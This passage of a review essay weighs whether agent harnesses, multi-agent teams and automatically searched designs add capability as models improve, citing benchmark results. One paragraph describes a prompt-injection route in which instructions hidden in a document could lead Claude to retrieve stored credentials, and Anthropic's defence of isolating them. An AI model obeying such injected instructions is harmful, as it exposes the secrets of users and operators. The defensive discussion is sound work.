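The full version improved on the fixed harness by about 80% with both models. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to match symbols but misread their shapes. With notes only, it tried one combination after another and finished one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote a short program that read the symbols pixel by pixel and recognised them even when rotated or mirrored. It then finished all six levels in 256 actions. More attempts with the same misreading would probably not have helped.

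Wang and colleagues also tested five games from EdgeBench, in which the agent writes a program to do things such as explore a dungeon or manage a theme park. With a 12-hour limit, per-task revision scored 11% higher on average and did better in seven of the ten comparisons.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of test to how much a better harness can help on each. On Terminal-Bench, the models already do well, a command line is enough for most tasks they can solve, and the remaining failures may come from the models themselves. The games are difficult and unfamiliar, and they give detailed feedback during play. They add that developers may already have optimised the models for Terminal-Bench during training.

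In the comparison behind the 80% figure, both methods could take at most 2,000 actions per game, but this limit didn't count the times the agents ran their own tools between actions. They did so 132 times per game with Opus and 197 times with GPT-5.6 Terra. The result therefore shows that the agents used their actions better, but not that they would have won with equal computation. EdgeBench's time limit included the time spent editing the harness, so its smaller gain is better evidence of an advantage on a matched budget, although it covers only five games.

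### One agent or several

This objection applies especially to designs with several agents. If five agents discuss a question for three rounds, the harness makes about fifteen model calls instead of the one that a single agent makes.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examines nine published studies. In one of them, a single run scored 67.0% on average, a majority vote among five agents' first answers scored 74.7%, and a debate among the five agents scored 71.5%. The extra answers added 7.7 points, and the discussion then lost 3.2 of them. If the debate is compared only with a single run, it seems to add 4.5 points.

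In the nine studies that allowed this comparison, multi-agent systems beat a single pass in 123 cases. In 53 of those, the advantage disappeared against a baseline that also used several samples, though many of these 53 gains had been small enough to be due to chance. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the share of gains that disappear may be lower in the literature as a whole. Multi-agent systems were ahead on average in only one study, by two points, based on two configurations.

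Discussion can also use a great deal of text. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), one agent told to work carefully and check its answer scored 66.7% on a set of hard questions using 619 tokens, while a debate with the same model scored 60.7% using 17,401.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) argues from theory that when one agent summarises its findings for another, the message can't contain more information about the answer than the first agent had, and may contain less. An agent that made perfect use of everything in its context window would therefore lose nothing by working alone. Consistent with this, single agents in the paper's experiments matched or beat teams that used the same number of reasoning tokens on questions that require several linked facts. But real models don't use long inputs perfectly, so the argument also implies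 that dividing the input can help when one agent would overlook something.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists three other situations in which communication can help: when the agents start with different information, when an outside check can catch bad changes, and when the agents run on different models that make different mistakes.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six tests, with the same tools and the same maximum total number of steps, and found both large gains and large losses. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%, because its members could research different parts of a question in parallel. On a Minecraft planning test, the single agent scored 56.8% and the teams between 17.0% and 34.6%. To craft a wall, the single agent looked up the recipe,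 placed the stone and crafted the item. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, though every agent could already see the inventory.

Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that more agents tend to help if a single agent solves less than about 45% of the tasks, and to hurt if it solves more. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the rule on customer service with simulated customers. They limited how much text a team of three agents could write, based on how much the single agent had used. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid combinations of model and subject area, and tied in the other. In two of these combinations the rule predicted a benefit, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as much text.

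However, the agent that made that team's plans never saw the tool descriptions, and about three quarters of its orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi planned to fix this and rerun the experiment but did not. Their result shows that a badly connected team loses to a single agent, which is weaker evidence against teams in general.

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared a simple vote among five answers with six systems that automatically design teams of agents. The vote usually scored at least as well, sometimes for a tenth of the cost, although some teams did better on very hard maths problems. The researchers also designed a team by hand for a set of questions about investors and share prices. One agent worked out the structure of the question, others looked up prices and calculated profits, and ordinary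 code compared the results. GPT-5 scored 57.0% with the vote and 96.5% with this team, at a similar cost.

Extra computation can't explain that gain of almost 40 points. But the researchers wrote the questions to suit a team, and a single agent that could run code might have achieved part of the gain.

### Is repetition a design?

A defender of the original argument could reply that sampling and selection is itself a design, which is true but incomplete. A harness that makes five attempts, tests each one and submits the best combines model calls and checks, and it uses extra computation to solve more tasks. On Terminal-Bench it raised the average from 67.6% to 82.0%, a gain for anyone who needs the tasks done.

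Computation alone doesn't produce that gain either. Using the tests to choose the answer, instead of leaving the choice to the model, raised parallel sampling's score from 72.3% to 82.0%, with five attempts in both cases.

The reply supports the claim that capabilities can rise without changes to the models. As computation gets cheaper, people can afford more attempts, and a harness from several years ago will solve more tasks than it used to. But this needs no new designs, so it doesn't support the claim that people will keep inventing useful ones. Extra attempts also have diminishing returns. With tests, the first five attempts raised Opus 4.6's score from 69.9% to 84.8%, and the next five raised it only to 88.7%.

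A new design should therefore get credit only for its improvement over the best older design on the same budget. Davidson and colleagues' review doesn't subtract what the older design would gain from that budget, so some of its compute-equivalent gains partly measure repetition. By this standard, LATS added nothing on HumanEval with GPT-4, and most debates and automatically designed teams add little or nothing. The finance teams do improve on older designs, at least on their own tests. Schema probably does too, because it cost less per completed level than the basic harness on DiG-bench. These designs supply something repetition can't, such as exact calculation, a check against past observations or a way to research several things separately.

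Jwalapuram and colleagues examined 14 workflows that one automatic search method had produced. Seven just ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers, and four of those seven did worse than the five-answer vote. If many published designs also just repeat a prompt and combine the answers, a forecaster who counts designs will overestimate how fast people are finding new ones.

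## Do better models make designs unnecessary?

A design that beats older ones on a matched budget can still lose its value when the next model comes out. Absorption happens when a later model does unaided what an earlier model needed a design to do. If most designs are absorbed within months, people have to keep inventing new ones just to stay slightly ahead of what models can do alone.

### The bitter lesson

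The best-known argument that better models will make designs unnecessary predates language model harnesses. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. Researchers tend to work as if the available computation were fixed, so they build their own knowledge of a problem into the program. This helps for a while, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and within a few years a method that can use more of it outperforms the hand-built one. In chess, for example, programs that relied on massive search beat those built on human understanding of the game.

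Martin (2025) applies this to programs around language models, arguing that the structure people impose on a model often limits its ability to use growing computation. One of his own projects, which Lee (2026) retells in *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, is an example. In 2024, Martin built a program that researched a question and wrote a report. Models could not yet use tools reliably, so he fixed the workflow in advance. One call divided the report into sections, parallel workers wrote one section each, and a final step joined them. When models got better at using tools, he switched to a team of agents but still had each agent write its own section. The agents communicated poorly and the reports were disjointed. The system improved when he dropped that rule and left all the writing to a single final step.

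Rogers (2026) distinguishes a "hard" reading of Sutton, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that approaches based on human knowledge have historically lost to those based on computation. The soft reading allows many designs. Sutton himself named search and learning as the methods that make the best use of growing computation, and a harness that samples many answers and tests them does a kind of search. His lesson is mainly a warning about designs that dictate how to solve a problem, as Martin's first workflow did.

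Modern chess programs fit this reading. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) points out that Stockfish, the leading program since 2020, kept its clever search algorithms. Its developers replaced the human-made rules for judging a position with a small neural network, using techniques from a rival program. Stockfish is now a hand-written program around a learned part, much like a harness around a model.

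### "No part of Claude Code"

Some of the strongest support for absorption comes from people who build harnesses at AI companies. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in an interview transcribed by Versolexis that "there is no part of Claude Code that was around six months ago". His team builds for the model it expects in six months. According to *All insights*, a set of notes on the same interview, he described a constant choice between engineering work that might extend capability by 10–20% and waiting for the next model. According to *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Web Directions' summary of another interview, Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, also expects more capable models to replace harnesses eventually.

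Lee goes further and predicts that the next generation of models will make almost all harness code unnecessary, so developers should plan to throw it away after about 90 days. His example is a harness from the company Browser Use with only about 600 lines of code. When the agent needs to upload a file and the harness has no function for that, the agent writes one.

*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed over 80% of the system prompt (the standing instructions that go into every call) from its harness, Claude Code, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, and measured no loss on its coding evaluations. Anthropic used to instruct the model to write no comments in code by default, because earlier models often wrote incorrect ones. It now instructs the model to match the surrounding code. Ten months earlier, Anthropic had shortened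 the prompt much less for Sonnet 4.5, from 188 lines to 169, according to a comparison of versions in *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025).

The 80% figure overstates how much of the text the models no longer need, because Anthropic moved some of it elsewhere. It put its instructions for code review and verification into skills, which are files of guidance that the model loads when it needs them. It also leaves the full descriptions of some tools out of the input until the model searches for them.

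Cherny's remark is also compatible with a large harness, since a team can replace every part in six months without making the whole smaller. When Claude Code's source code leaked in 2026, it contained a complex orchestration layer, reasoning loops and persistent memory, according to TechTalks' *Why harness engineering is becoming the new AI moat* (2026). The leak shows how much Anthropic had built, but not how much each part helped.

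### How a design gets into the weights

Absorption can happen because a harness produces the training data that makes it unnecessary. Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), in *From Medprompt to o1*, describe a method called the Self-Taught Reasoner, which works like this:

1. The model writes several chains of reasoning for each problem.
2. A program discards the chains that lead to a wrong answer.
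3. Developers train the model on the remaining chains and repeat the process.

The first two steps are an ordinary design that samples chains and filters them. After training, the model is more likely to write a good chain on its first attempt, without a filter.

Reinforcement learning can do something similar for whole tasks. Developers run the model in a harness, score the outcomes and adjust the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. The model can then learn when to plan, when to use a tool and when to stop, which the harness's code used to decide. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before answering. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, OpenAI's former research head, Bob McGrew, said the main difference between o1-preview and its successor o3 was that o3 added tool use to that reasoning. He considered this an obvious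 improvement that still took months. ReAct had combined reasoning and tool use from outside the model in 2022, about three years before o3.

Lee expects delegation to other agents to follow the same path. He also warns that a harness can interfere with learning. If the harness retries every failed tool call during training, the model never has to learn to recover from one.

Training a model inside a harness also fits it to that harness's tool descriptions, loop and stopping rules. Lee thinks this is why a model tends to do better in its own developer's harness, although in the coding comparisons described earlier the advantage was typically a few points at most.

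Joint training doesn't guarantee the best harness for every task. Lee cites a benchmark on which, with Opus 4.5, another company's harness, Letta Code, scored 59.1% and Claude Code scored 41.6%. Letta Code's makers reported the result themselves, and the benchmark rewards long-term memory, which their harness specialises in. With models from OpenAI and Google, Letta Code came within a few points of the developers' own harnesses but did not beat them.

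### Medprompt before and after o1

The clearest before-and-after case is Medprompt, a Microsoft design for answering multiple-choice medical questions with GPT-4. It fetched similar questions from a database and added them to the input, with worked reasoning that GPT-4 had written. It then sampled several answers, shuffling the options each time, and took a majority vote. Medprompt removed nearly half of the errors on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, without changing the model's weights.

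In 2024, Nori and colleagues, some of whom had worked on Medprompt, tested o1-preview with only the question and a simple instruction.

| Test | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt | o1-preview alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 84.4% | 90.2% | 96.0% |
| Japanese medical licensing exam, 2024 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| MedMCQA | 76.4% | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| Clinical knowledge (MMLU) | 89.1% | 95.8% | 93.6% |

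Medprompt stayed ahead of o1-preview only on clinical knowledge. On MedQA, o1-preview also cost less than GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. Memorised answers probably don't explain the result, because the Japanese exam took place after o1's knowledge cutoff.

But even when a new model alone beats an old model with a design, the design can still help the new model. Nori and colleagues therefore tried parts of Medprompt with o1-preview. Adding five solved examples lowered its MedQA score, and on most of the other tests examples made no difference or lowered scores. The model already reasoned step by step, so prompts to do so were unnecessary, and OpenAI advised against them. Voting among several answers still helped on every test. It needs no knowledge of medicine and only uses more computation, so the soft reading of Sutton would predict that it keeps helping.

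When a design stops improving scores, a newer model may have absorbed the capability it added, or that capability may have been lost. Suppose a design raises an old model's score from 60% to 80%. If a new model scores 85% with or without the design, it has absorbed the gain, and users are better off than before even though the design now adds nothing. If the new model instead scores 65% with or without the design, the gain has been lost, perhaps because it depended on a quirk of the old model. In the case of absorption, a forecaster shouldn't subtract the old gain from total capability or add it to the new model's score.

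Newer models have partly absorbed the step-by-step prompts that helped PaLM so much with the school maths problems of GSM8K. A small replication on a personal blog, *chain-of-thought in large language models*, found that such prompts had almost no effect on versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 93–96% on GSM8K and a set of common-sense questions with or without them. Scores that high leave little room for any design to help. On many other tasks, step-by-step prompts never helped much, so there was little to absorb. *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, which covers over 100 papers and new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, found large benefits mainly in maths and logic.

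### Mid-strength models gain the most

In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the weakest models did not gain the most from a harness, though they should have if better models simply needed less help. They ran six models on streams of tasks. After each batch, another model read the records and updated the harness, mostly by writing skills. Three models took turns writing the updates. The table shows each model's largest gain in percentage points, with its success rate before any updates in brackets.

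| Model | Gain in bug fixing | Gain in tool use | Gain in skill-based tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 4.4 (from 3.6%) | 1.0 (from 3.6%) | 5.8 (from 0.0%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.3 (from 20.7%) | 4.3 (from 25.0%) | 1.1 (from 4.7%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8 (from 26.2%) | 7.0 (from 28.0%) | 7.0 (from 0.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.4 (from 66.0%) | 3.6 (from 42.4%) | 15.1 (from 5.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 (from 73.2%) | 3.2 (from 54.0%) | 3.5 (from 24.4%) |
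| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6 (from 74.2%) | 3.6 (from 61.0%) | 5.8 (from 25.6%) |

On bug fixing (SWE-bench Verified) and tool use (MCP-Atlas), models of middling strength gained the most. The pattern is less regular on skill-based tasks (SkillsBench), although the largest gain again went to a model that was neither the weakest nor the strongest. Choosing the best of three results inflates all of these gains somewhat.

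The weakest model gained little because it rarely used what the harness offered. On the skill-based tasks, Qwen3-32B loaded a skill in only 25% of its runs, and followed the skill in 14% of those. It therefore used a skill as intended in fewer than 4% of its runs. Opus 4.6 did so in about 72%. Even when Qwen3-32B began by following a skill, it drifted away from it as the task went on. (A language model judged whether the agents followed their skills, so these figures are approximate.)

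Lin and colleagues suggest that the strongest models gained less because they already solved many of the tasks. That probably explains only some of the pattern on bug fixing. Qwen3-235B's gain there equals 24% of the tasks it had been failing, while Opus's equals only 10%. The tasks Opus had been failing may have been harder, or the skills may have covered things it could already do.

On tool use, the two models' gains are almost the same as a share of previous failures, at about 10% for GPT-OSS-120B and 9% for Opus. Opus was still failing 39% of the tool-use tasks and about three quarters of the skill-based ones, so a lack of room to improve can't explain its small gains on either. The study supports absorption much more strongly for familiar coding work than for other tasks.

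### Nine days and four months

Leaderboards give a rough measure of how long a system that combines model calls stays ahead of single models. On 3 February 2026, a system by Johan Land led ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, with 72.9%. Within nine days, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6%. In May 2026, Google's AI co-mathematician scored 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

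The FrontierMath scores come from different sets of problems, because Astra was tested on a corrected version. If some of the original problems had wrong reference answers, a system could have lost points for correct solutions, so part of the 50-point difference may come from the corrections. The lead was also at most four months, because another model could have passed 48% before September.

A product sold as one model may also combine several model calls internally. If Google's Deep Think does, Land's system may have lost to another design. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the product's score comes from better weights and how much from how it combines calls.

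These comparisons pit a new model against an old system, so they don't show whether the design would still help if Land put the new model into it. It might add several points, as voting did for o1-preview, or lower the score. Two cases are also far too few to estimate a typical lead, especially since the system was overtaken in both. They do show that a design can put a system ahead of the best single models and that the system can lose that position almost immediately.

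### Removing one part at a time

In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described how successive models had changed a harness for building complete applications. The first version used Sonnet 4.5, which tended to stop work early as its context window filled up. Summarising the history didn't solve this, so the harness repeatedly started a new agent with an empty context window and a file of notes from the previous one. Opus 4.5 largely didn't stop early, so the engineer removed the restarts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says they "had become dead weight". The restarts were no longer useful because the problem they corrected was mostly gone, so the model didn't need to learn to restart itself.

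The next version used Opus 4.5 and divided the work among three agents. A planner turned a one-sentence request into a detailed specification, a generator built one feature at a time, and an evaluator clicked through the running application to look for bugs. When asked for a program to make retro video games, a single agent produced one in which the games did not respond to the controls. The three agents produced a working one at more than 20 times the cost. (The engineer did not report spending the same amount on repeated attempts by a single agent, so extra computation may explain part of the improvement.)

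The engineer then tried to simplify the harness. A radical first attempt could not match the earlier results, so the engineer switched to removing one part at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work. With the new model, the generator no longer had to build one feature at a time and could work coherently for over two hours. The engineer kept the planner, because without it the generator built applications with fewer features. The engineer also kept the evaluator but ran it only at the end. In a music program, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything.

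The evaluator helped with tasks near the limit of Opus 4.6's ability, but it was an unnecessary expense on work the model could do reliably alone. The engineer concluded that the space of interesting harness combinations "moves" as models improve, rather than shrinking. This is one person's judgement of a few applications, without repeated runs, but it could explain why benchmark evidence looks worse for designs. A benchmark's tasks stay the same, so models need less help with them as they improve, while people who use the models move on to harder work.

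According to slides from a lecture at Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, o1 works for seconds, o3 works for minutes, and a model that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad works for hours. Harnesses now work for days or weeks, according to the same slides.

Stronger models can also make new designs possible or more useful. Anthropic originally gave each agent a single environment for running code because earlier models could not manage several. Once later models could decide where to send each piece of work, the single environment became a limitation, because a failure there lost the state of everything the agent was working on. In Recursive Language Models, extra levels of model calls helped GPT-5 on the hardest test but often hurt a weaker model.

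### What has to stay outside the model

Some functions of a harness can't move into the model's weights. However good the model is, something has to fetch news published after its training, and a computer has to run the code it writes.

Permissions also have to stay outside the model, and this part of a harness becomes more important as models improve. In Anthropic's early setup, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same place as the credentials for other services. An attacker who hid instructions in a document that Claude read only had to get Claude to look up the credentials. Anthropic could have limited what each credential allowed, but it notes that this relies on assumptions about what Claude can't do with limited access, and Claude keeps getting more capable. Anthropic instead moved the credentials to a separate store that Claude's code can't reach.

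Anthropic also keeps a permanent log of every event outside the model, so if a harness crashes, a new one can read the log and continue. The model can use the same log to look up details that a summary left out.

Gu (2026), in *From Model Scaling to System Scaling*, uses functions like these to argue that future progress in AI agents will depend as much on the design of the surrounding system as on stronger models. He describes performance as a function of the model's reasoning and five other factors: memory, the choice of input, the choice of tools and subagents, the control loop, and checks and permissions. But he presents this as a way to organise the subject and does not measure the factors, so "as much" is not a measured comparison.

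Lin and colleagues' results count against an equal split, at least on their tests. On tool use, a given model's score varied by at most 5.1 points depending on which model had updated its harness, while Opus 4.6 led Qwen3-235B by 36 points before any updates. But the updates changed only the prompts, skills and memories, so a completely different harness might have mattered more.

Even if harnesses always remain necessary, they may not keep adding to capabilities. An agent that can't run code would fail most programming tasks, but every serious coding harness already lets it run code, so adding that function can't produce the same gain again. Permissions and logs make an agent safer and more dependable, and a log can let a long task resume after a crash, but neither helps a model solve a problem that is too hard for it. A new source of data or a new simulator could produce another large gain,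 because it would supply something that no model has in its weights. Much of that gain would come from the new tool rather than the harness, which might use it in a familiar way.

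## Can AI systems invent the next designs?

If later models absorb most designs, a steady supply of new ones depends on how fast people can invent them. AI systems that invented useful designs would remove this limit, because the supply would then depend on how much computation people used to search for them. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *RRSI* that an engineer improving a harness by hand can go only as fast as they can read the records of its failed runs.

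### Meta Agent Search

A harness is a program, and language models can write programs. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, therefore had GPT-4 write new designs and tested them with the cheaper GPT-3.5. Their system, Meta Agent Search, works like this:

1. An archive holds the code of known designs, such as chain-of-thought prompting, voting and debate.
2. GPT-4 receives the archive, describes an idea for a new design, and writes it as a function that takes in a task and returns an answer.
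3. GPT-4 reviews its proposal twice to check that it is new.
4. A program runs the design on a set of practice questions. If the code crashes, GPT-4 gets up to five chances to repair it.
5. The program adds the design to the archive with its score, and the process repeats from step 2.

The archive lets later designs reuse parts of earlier ones. In a 25-round search on small visual puzzles, the third design generated several chains of reasoning, refined the answers and combined the best. Many later designs used the same approach. Three feedback ideas appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12: using varied feedback, having separate "experts" judge qualities such as simplicity, and simulating a human critic. None scored well at first, but the best design of the search combined all three.

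Hu and colleagues also ran 30-round searches on four other tests. The table compares the results with the best of seven hand-built designs, all using GPT-3.5.

| Test | Best hand-built design | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 79.4 |
| Maths in several languages | 39.0 | 53.4 |
| Questions on many subjects | 65.9 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 31.6 | 34.6 |

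The last two gains are within the margin of error. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacked the knowledge needed for those questions, which no design of this kind could supply. Some of the designs also worked on other tests. One from the maths search scored 69.5% on GSM8K, the school maths problems, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-built design.

The search optimized only for accuracy, not cost, so some of these gains probably come from extra model calls. On the visual puzzles, Hu and colleagues also chose their top three designs using scores on the test questions, which makes those scores too high. Their results with other models are more informative. The design that did best with GPT-3.5 had an elaborate feedback system, but a simpler design beat it with each of the three other models, reaching 48.3% with Claude Sonnet.

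Each new design needed a full test, even if it was obviously poor. To avoid this, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSwift*, trained a small language model to predict a design's score. They tested 220 designs and used most of the results for training. The search could then discard candidates with low predicted scores without fully testing them. Their designs beat the best earlier ones by an average of 8.34% on seven benchmarks.

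### An agent that rewrites itself

Meta Agent Search never changes the agent that writes the designs, so a good design doesn't improve the search. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent edit its own code, so that improvements to the agent could also improve its later edits. Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier described a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible to find in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on tests instead.

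It starts with one agent, a model with a command line and a file editor. In each round, a program selects a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The parent reads the records of its own test, proposes a feature and adds it to its own code. If the resulting agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, because it may contain an idea that a later agent can use.

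After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The new features included better editing tools, ways to manage long inputs, and a review of the agent's work before it finished. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the full system beat both a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting and one that always built on the latest agent instead of an archive. The first comparison suggests that the agents got better at improving agents, not only at fixing bugs.

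But the starting agent was deliberately basic, and the headline scores came from the same tests that guided the search. The gain also looks small next to the scores of later models. In Xia and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 82.0% of SWE-bench Verified in a harness that no search had improved.

### Reading the whole record

Most automatic searches give the model only a score or a short summary for each earlier design. This can hide the cause of a failure, especially if the harness left out a fact many steps before the agent needed it. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) put the code, scores and full records of all earlier designs in a folder and let a coding agent search it. In the most demanding setting, the agent read a median of 82 files before proposing its next designs.

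Lee and colleagues tested whether the records mattered with a search for text-classification harnesses:

| What the proposing agent could read | Median design | Best design |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full records | 50.0% | 56.7% |

Independent proposals reached only 44.2% with the same number of harness tests, so the search made better use of its trials. On separate test questions, the chosen harness scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-built one, and added less than a quarter as much text to the input. It also did better on average on nine datasets not used in the search, scoring 73.1% compared with 70.2%.

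The other results are less impressive than they first appear. For hard maths problems, the search found a way to retrieve similar solved problems, which raised the average score of five models by 4.7 points. An ordinary keyword search gave 3.4 of those points. On 89 command-line tasks, the new harness scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for a hand-built harness that the search started from. Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, so this small lead might not hold on new ones.

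### Building a harness that works

A model may be able to build a working harness but not improve it reliably. It may also improve harnesses on average but fail to recognise when a change has made one worse. Even a model that can do all of these things may not be able to invent a new design principle.

The evidence is strongest for AI systems' ability to build harnesses. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a harness with only a command line and a way to submit an answer. Each model had up to 20 rounds to improve the harness for another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They could try their changes on 160 tasks, and *Evo-Bench* scored the final versions on 448 others. GPT-5.6 Sol did best overall.

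| Type of task | Starting harness | Sol's harness | Human-built harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 11.7 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
| Office work | 38.4 | 41.6 | 43.9 |
| General agent tasks | 48.4 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| Overall | 29.7 | 46.3 | 47.5 |

Search accounts for about 13 of the 16.6 points that Sol gained. The starting harness had no dedicated tools for searching the web or reading pages, and Sol wrote some. Adding these tools was useful engineering, but the need for them was fairly obvious. Sol's harness beat the human-built one only on the general tasks, and each model had just one run.

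Huang and colleagues had also chosen tasks on which better harnesses tended to score higher, so the gains would probably be smaller on ordinary tasks. Large gains are also easier when the starting harness is weak. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), a similar test, the starting harness scored 24.1% on command-line tasks. Existing coding harnesses scored between 33.3% and 60.7% with the same model, before anyone had optimised them for the test.

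In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) had models build harnesses for the video games of ARC-AGI-3. All 27 attempts produced a harness that ran, but scores ranged from zero to nearly 100. The final versions of GPT-6 Astra's harnesses scored between 92.6 and 97.6. Astra may not have needed them, since it scores 99.9 on the official leaderboard with a simple harness that preserves its reasoning. Opus 5's harnesses averaged 40 after two revisions, while a human-built harness scored 100 with the same model and settings.

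### Improving it on other tasks

Lehmann and Vahdati mainly asked whether the models could improve the harnesses they had built. They tested nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, with three attempts each. In each of these 27 lineages, the model built a harness and then rewrote its code twice, each time after receiving the harness's complete record on five development games. The researchers ran all three versions on 20 held-out games and gave the model no feedback from them.

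| Games | First version | After two revisions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 26.1 | 34.6 | 8.42 |
| Held-out | 24.5 | 27.3 | 2.80 |

They define the adaptation gap as the difference between these gains:

gap = gain on development games − gain on held-out games = 8.42 − 2.80 = 5.62 points

The 95% interval for the gap runs from 1.78 to 9.77 points, which excludes zero, so the revisions probably helped more on the games whose records the model had read. Looking only at those games would have made the improvement seem three times as large.

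The held-out gain is uncertain. Its interval runs from −1.44 to 7.35 points, so the revisions may have had no average benefit or a fairly useful one. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a true average gain of about 6.5 points, but less than a 25% chance of detecting one of 2.8 points. The result is good evidence that two revisions don't add ten points on average, but they could still add three or four.

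The average also combines large gains and large losses. In one lineage, Sol changed how the harness managed memory and limited its actions, and the held-out score rose from 29 to 54. In another, Sol's revisions cut the cost per game from $31 to $7, but the score fell from 44 to 22. These changes are too large to be ordinary variation, because ten runs of one unchanged harness had a standard deviation of four points.

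*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI data company Scale, found similar limits with older models. In 105 runs on five benchmarks, coding agents tried to improve another agent and could test their work eight times. The best set-ups raised scores by an average of about 8–9% on the three benchmarks where tools help, but almost nothing improved on the two reasoning benchmarks.

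The agents in that study explored few kinds of change and tended to edit prompts instead of the program's structure. Their improvements often failed to carry over to other models. The newer models in Lehmann and Vahdati's study changed structure more often, reorganising things such as memory or the order of decisions in 22 of their 27 first revisions, but their gains were still unreliable.

On the tool-use tasks, Ursekar and colleagues found that the best version usually came in the first half of a run. It would tend to come late if the agents were learning to make better proposals, and would be equally likely to come at any point if every proposal were an independent draw from the same distribution. The early peaks suggest that the agents learned little from their failures, at least with only eight tests. Most of the models in Evo-Bench stopped before using all their rounds, and some made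 their harnesses worse after a strong start.

### Knowing when to keep the old version

Lehmann and Vahdati allowed the models to leave a harness unchanged, but no model ever did. Even the smallest of the 54 revisions added or removed 84 lines of code.

The researchers then calculated how the results would have changed if they had kept whichever of the three versions did best on the development games. The average held-out gain would have been 4.53 points instead of 2.80, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. This rule would have kept the original harness in nine lineages and reduced the number that got worse from 12 to five. The researchers came up with the rule after seeing the held-out results, so it needs a new test.

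This suggests that models can produce better harnesses more reliably than they can choose among them. A simple program can do the choosing, though. Xia and colleagues built such a program for RRSI, their search method, and set rules for which changes it could propose and keep:

- Each proposal can contain only a few separate edits, and the limit falls during the search. Later on, it is easier to tell which edit caused a gain.
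- Before testing a proposal, a model checks it for names, values or answers from the test tasks and rejects it if it finds any.
- The researchers first run the unchanged harness several times to see how much its score varies. They reject a new version if it falls further below the best score so far than this variation could explain.
- A version that costs more to run must bring a large enough gain.
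- If a part of the harness stops contributing, the search marks it for removal.

Xia and colleagues compared RRSI with four earlier methods, including Meta-Harness. All five started from the same harness, used Opus 4.8 and tested the same number of candidates. The methods searched on 120 legal tasks, and the researchers then tested the resulting harnesses on three other benchmarks of professional work.

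| Method | Gain on the tasks used for the search | Average gain on the other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| HarnessX | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| TTHE | 1.7 | −1.7 |
| AHE | 1.3 | −0.5 |
| RRSI | 1.1 | 4.0 |

RRSI had the smallest gain on the tasks it searched on and by far the largest on other tasks, where its average score rose from 39.7 to 43.6. When Xia and colleagues removed all the rules, the gain on the legal tasks tripled and most of the gain on other tasks disappeared. In their coding and engineering experiments, scores also rose on every benchmark outside the search. These results are the best evidence so far that an automatic search can find improvements that carry over to different work.

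Some of the improvement may still come from extra computation. RRSI's harness used 55% more tokens per attempt than the original harness, and Xia and colleagues did not give the original the same budget. They were also testing their own method. The coding gains were much smaller on tasks not used in the search. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the harness gained 14.1 points on the command-line tasks used for the search, but only 2.2 on bug fixing.

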